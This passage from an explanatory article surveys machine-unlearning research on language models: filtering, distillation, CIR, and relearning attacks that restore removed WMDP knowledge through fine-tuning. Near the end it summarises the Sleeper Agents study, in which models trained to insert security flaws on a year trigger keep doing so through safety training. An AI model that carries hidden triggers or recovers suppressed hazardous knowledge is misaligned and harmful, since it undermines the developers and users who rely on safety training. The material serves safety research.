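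Filtering a real pretraining set is harder than sorting Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues, who found that filtering withstands fine-tuning better than later unlearning does. Their classifier for hazardous biology caught 98% of the relevant text, but only 44% of what it flagged was relevant, and the filter discarded over 8% of the training data. If the classifier was equally precise across the whole training set, more than half of the discarded text, about 4.5% of all the data, was harmless. A classifier that flagged less text would keep some of that harmless text but miss more of the hazardous material.

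A filtered model can still use information that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found this weakness in their models, and Shilov and colleagues expect it in theirs. Filtering takes away only what the model could have recalled and leaves its general ability to read and apply a technical document. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so a developer who discovers the problem afterwards has to pretrain the model again.

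### Copying the answers into a fresh network

A developer with a trained model can avoid most of the labelling by training a new network to reproduce its answers. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first showed why correcting the original model's answers isn't enough. They trained a network of 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual network to match the English-only network's next-token probabilities on both English and Korean text, until their outputs were almost indistinguishable.

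When the team then trained both networks on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where the team tried to remove multiplication and division, and the comparison network had learned only addition and subtraction. So even if a model's outputs match those of a model that never had an ability, the ability may only be suppressed.

This is partly because the training loss measures only the difference between the two sets of outputs. Once they match, the gradient is close to zero, so any structure for Korean that doesn't affect the outputs stays in the weights.

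A network trained from random weights to match the same outputs had no such structure to keep, and it relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only network. Training one network on the outputs of another is called distillation. In practice, a developer doesn't have a model that never learned the unwanted ability, so Lee and colleagues used a model that had undergone unlearning as the teacher. Each new network relearned the ability much more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as a network trained on filtered data.

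The quality of the teacher matters because the new network also copies any unwanted ability the teacher still shows. In arithmetic, where the aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, the model trained with RMU still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems. A method that makes the model's predictions on unwanted material as uncertain as possible did better, with 1.3% and 80%. Distillation from the RMU model gave a less robust result.

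Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

At α = 0 the weights don't change, and at α = β = 1 they are random. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and receives a little noise. Distillation from the undamaged copy then restores the wanted abilities. With more damage, the model relearned the unwanted ability more slowly, but distillation took longer. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the computation and required labels for 0.01% of the pretraining data.

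The results were weaker on Gemma 2 2B, a model that people actually use. The method made WMDP knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and some other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining. This is plausible, but fully repairing a large model would take far more compute than an SFT run. Developers who already distil their models to make them cheaper to run could apply unlearning first with little extra compute.

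### Unlearning that disturbs little else

Filtering and distillation both depend on weights that never learned the ability, or have lost most of what they learned. Some work suggests that a small, targeted change to an existing model can also remove facts. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) argue that most unlearning is easy to reverse because it damages the wrong parts of the model.

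A model can stop answering "Paris" when asked for the capital of France because it has lost that fact, or because it has become worse at dealing with capitals in general. In one example, the update that unlearned the Paris fact was estimated to weaken "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much as it weakened the Paris fact. The estimate was based on the similarity of the two weight updates, much as the product of two gradients predicts how training on one demonstration affects another. In the second case, retraining on other capitals would repair the shared processing, and the model would answer "Paris" again. This could explain why Deeb and Roger recovered facts by retraining on unrelated ones.

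CIR tries to leave the shared processing alone. A weight update is the product of an activation and a gradient. Before calculating it, the program finds the directions in which activations and gradients vary most across the unlearning texts, and subtracts them:

a′ = a − Σₖ (a · vₖ) vₖ

Here a is the activation minus its component along the average direction, and each vₖ is one of the most common directions of variation. Removing these directions should leave mostly what is specific to the fact. The team removed 24 of them from the activations and 36 from the gradients.

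Tests of CIR on WMDP questions used Llama 3.1 8B and the same kind of split as Deeb and Roger. Unlearning stopped as soon as the loss on general text had risen by 0.1%. After retraining, accuracy on the held-back facts stayed far below that of models unlearned with other methods. Across 50 runs, retraining usually reversed only the unlearning that had happened after the 0.1% threshold.

Sondej and Yang chose the threshold by trial and error, taking the highest value at which the pattern held, so other models may need a different one. They also say that CIR disturbs general performance 30 times less than its competitors, but that ratio comes from their stopping rules, which allowed a disturbance of 0.1% for CIR and 3% for the others. The comparison still favours CIR, because the competitors achieved almost nothing under the 0.1% limit.

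In May 2026, a different team, Xiao, Xu and colleagues, repeated the test on the same model in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They applied Sondej and Yang's unlearning loss with and without CIR. The table gives accuracy on the held-back questions, where guessing would give about 25%.

| | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, retrained | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
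| Original model | 57.6% (no unlearning) | not given | 64.0% (no unlearning) | not given |
| Without CIR | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| With CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| With CIR and a further change | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

CIR clearly helped. Without it, unlearning raised the loss on general text by 13% and 36%, compared with 0.1% with CIR, and retraining restored nearly all the unlearned knowledge. But some knowledge survived even with CIR, since the retrained model regained about 37% of the original's advantage over guessing on the cyber questions and about 12% on the biology questions. Sondej and Yang noticed that the right answer was often the longest option on questions where retraining helped, so the cyber figure may include some successful guessing.

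The further change in the last row applies the same idea to the loss itself, so that unlearning targets the less common directions in the activations. Xiao and colleagues explain the benefit with an approximation for how much of a change retraining reverses:

share reversed along direction k ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σₖ² × steps)

σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, and c is a constant. If the exponent is −3 for a common direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change there. Along a direction with one-hundredth of the variance, the exponent is −0.03, and the same retraining reverses only 3%. The formula treats the network as approximately linear, but the team's measurements show the same pattern, with retraining often reversing more than 90% of the change along the most common directions.

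These results seem to conflict with *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026), which reports that none of the methods tested withstood fine-tuning. The researchers applied RMU, another published method called ELM and their own method, K-FADE, to a 7-billion-parameter model. All three lowered its score on WMDP biology from 64% to about 30%. Brief further training restored nearly all of the original performance, and for RMU and ELM, training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to do this.

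CIR was not among the methods they tested, so the findings are compatible. The comparison may even support Sondej and Yang's explanation. K-FADE aims to change a model's other outputs as little as possible, and it changed them less than RMU and ELM did, but it still lowered the MMLU score from 58.4% to 57.2%. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, CIR lowered it by only 0.1 to 0.3 points with the same loss as in the table. The models and measures differ, so CIR and K-FADE would have to be run on the same model to show that the amount of disturbance is what matters.

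McKinney and colleagues suggest a different remedy for developers who offer fine-tuning but keep the weights private. They saved the difference between the weights before and after unlearning, then added it again after further training. This suppressed much of the knowledge again, even when the further training included some of the unlearned material. It doesn't help once the weights are public, because anyone who has them can leave out the correction.

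### Facts, skills and dispositions

Most of the evidence on unlearning in existing models concerns facts, partly because facts are easiest to test. A researcher can split 785 unrelated facts into two independent sets. Multiplication problems can't be split this way, because a model that practices on half of them learns to solve the other half. The relearning ratio suits skills better, and the best evidence on skills comes from the small networks that learned to count, multiply or predict Korean.

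CIR may also work less well on skills. It removes common directions to isolate the unwanted knowledge, which relies on that knowledge being rare. Writing harmful software uses much of the same processing as writing other software, so an update that avoided everything they share might have little left to remove. Separable parameters and distillation depend less on rarity, which may be why they worked on a whole language.

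Dispositions, such as tendencies to seek power or deceive people, are harder still. Sondej and Yang point out that the relevant directions are probably common across training texts, and leave the problem to future work. The relearning ratio is also less informative here, because a disposition can be quick to learn for the first time. In the trading experiment, a model that had not trained on any documents about the charter learned to favour the charter's crews from 164 demonstrations. If a model returned to an old disposition after 164 examples, it might have kept the disposition or learned it again.

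In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether a trained behaviour still appears in situations that later training didn't cover. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including SFT, RL and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The models continued to insert flaws when the prompt gave 2024, and the behaviour persisted most in the largest models. Training on the provoking prompts could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

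The SFT loss in this experiment covered only demonstrations without the trigger. Training on them directly changed p(response | ordinary prompt) but affected p(response | prompt with the trigger) only through shared weights. The model had already learned to respond differently to the two kinds of prompt, so little of the change carried over. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces the triggered behavior, because the researchers deliberately trained it into the model.

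In the trading experiment, by contrast, a few conflicting demonstrations undid most of the effect of a far larger set of charter documents, probably because the demonstrations came from the same task as the test. How long a trained behavior lasts therefore seems to depend more on whether later training covers the situations where it appears than on how much training produced it.

Later in 2024, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues tried to reach such situations without knowing the trigger. Their method, latent adversarial training, alters a model's internal activations during training to provoke the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to respond well anyway. They reported that it eliminated behaviour tied to a hidden trigger more effectively than earlier training. But good behaviour when the trigger is present is evidence only about outputs, and Lee and colleagues' bilingual network shows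 that outputs can match almost perfectly while an ability remains in the weights.
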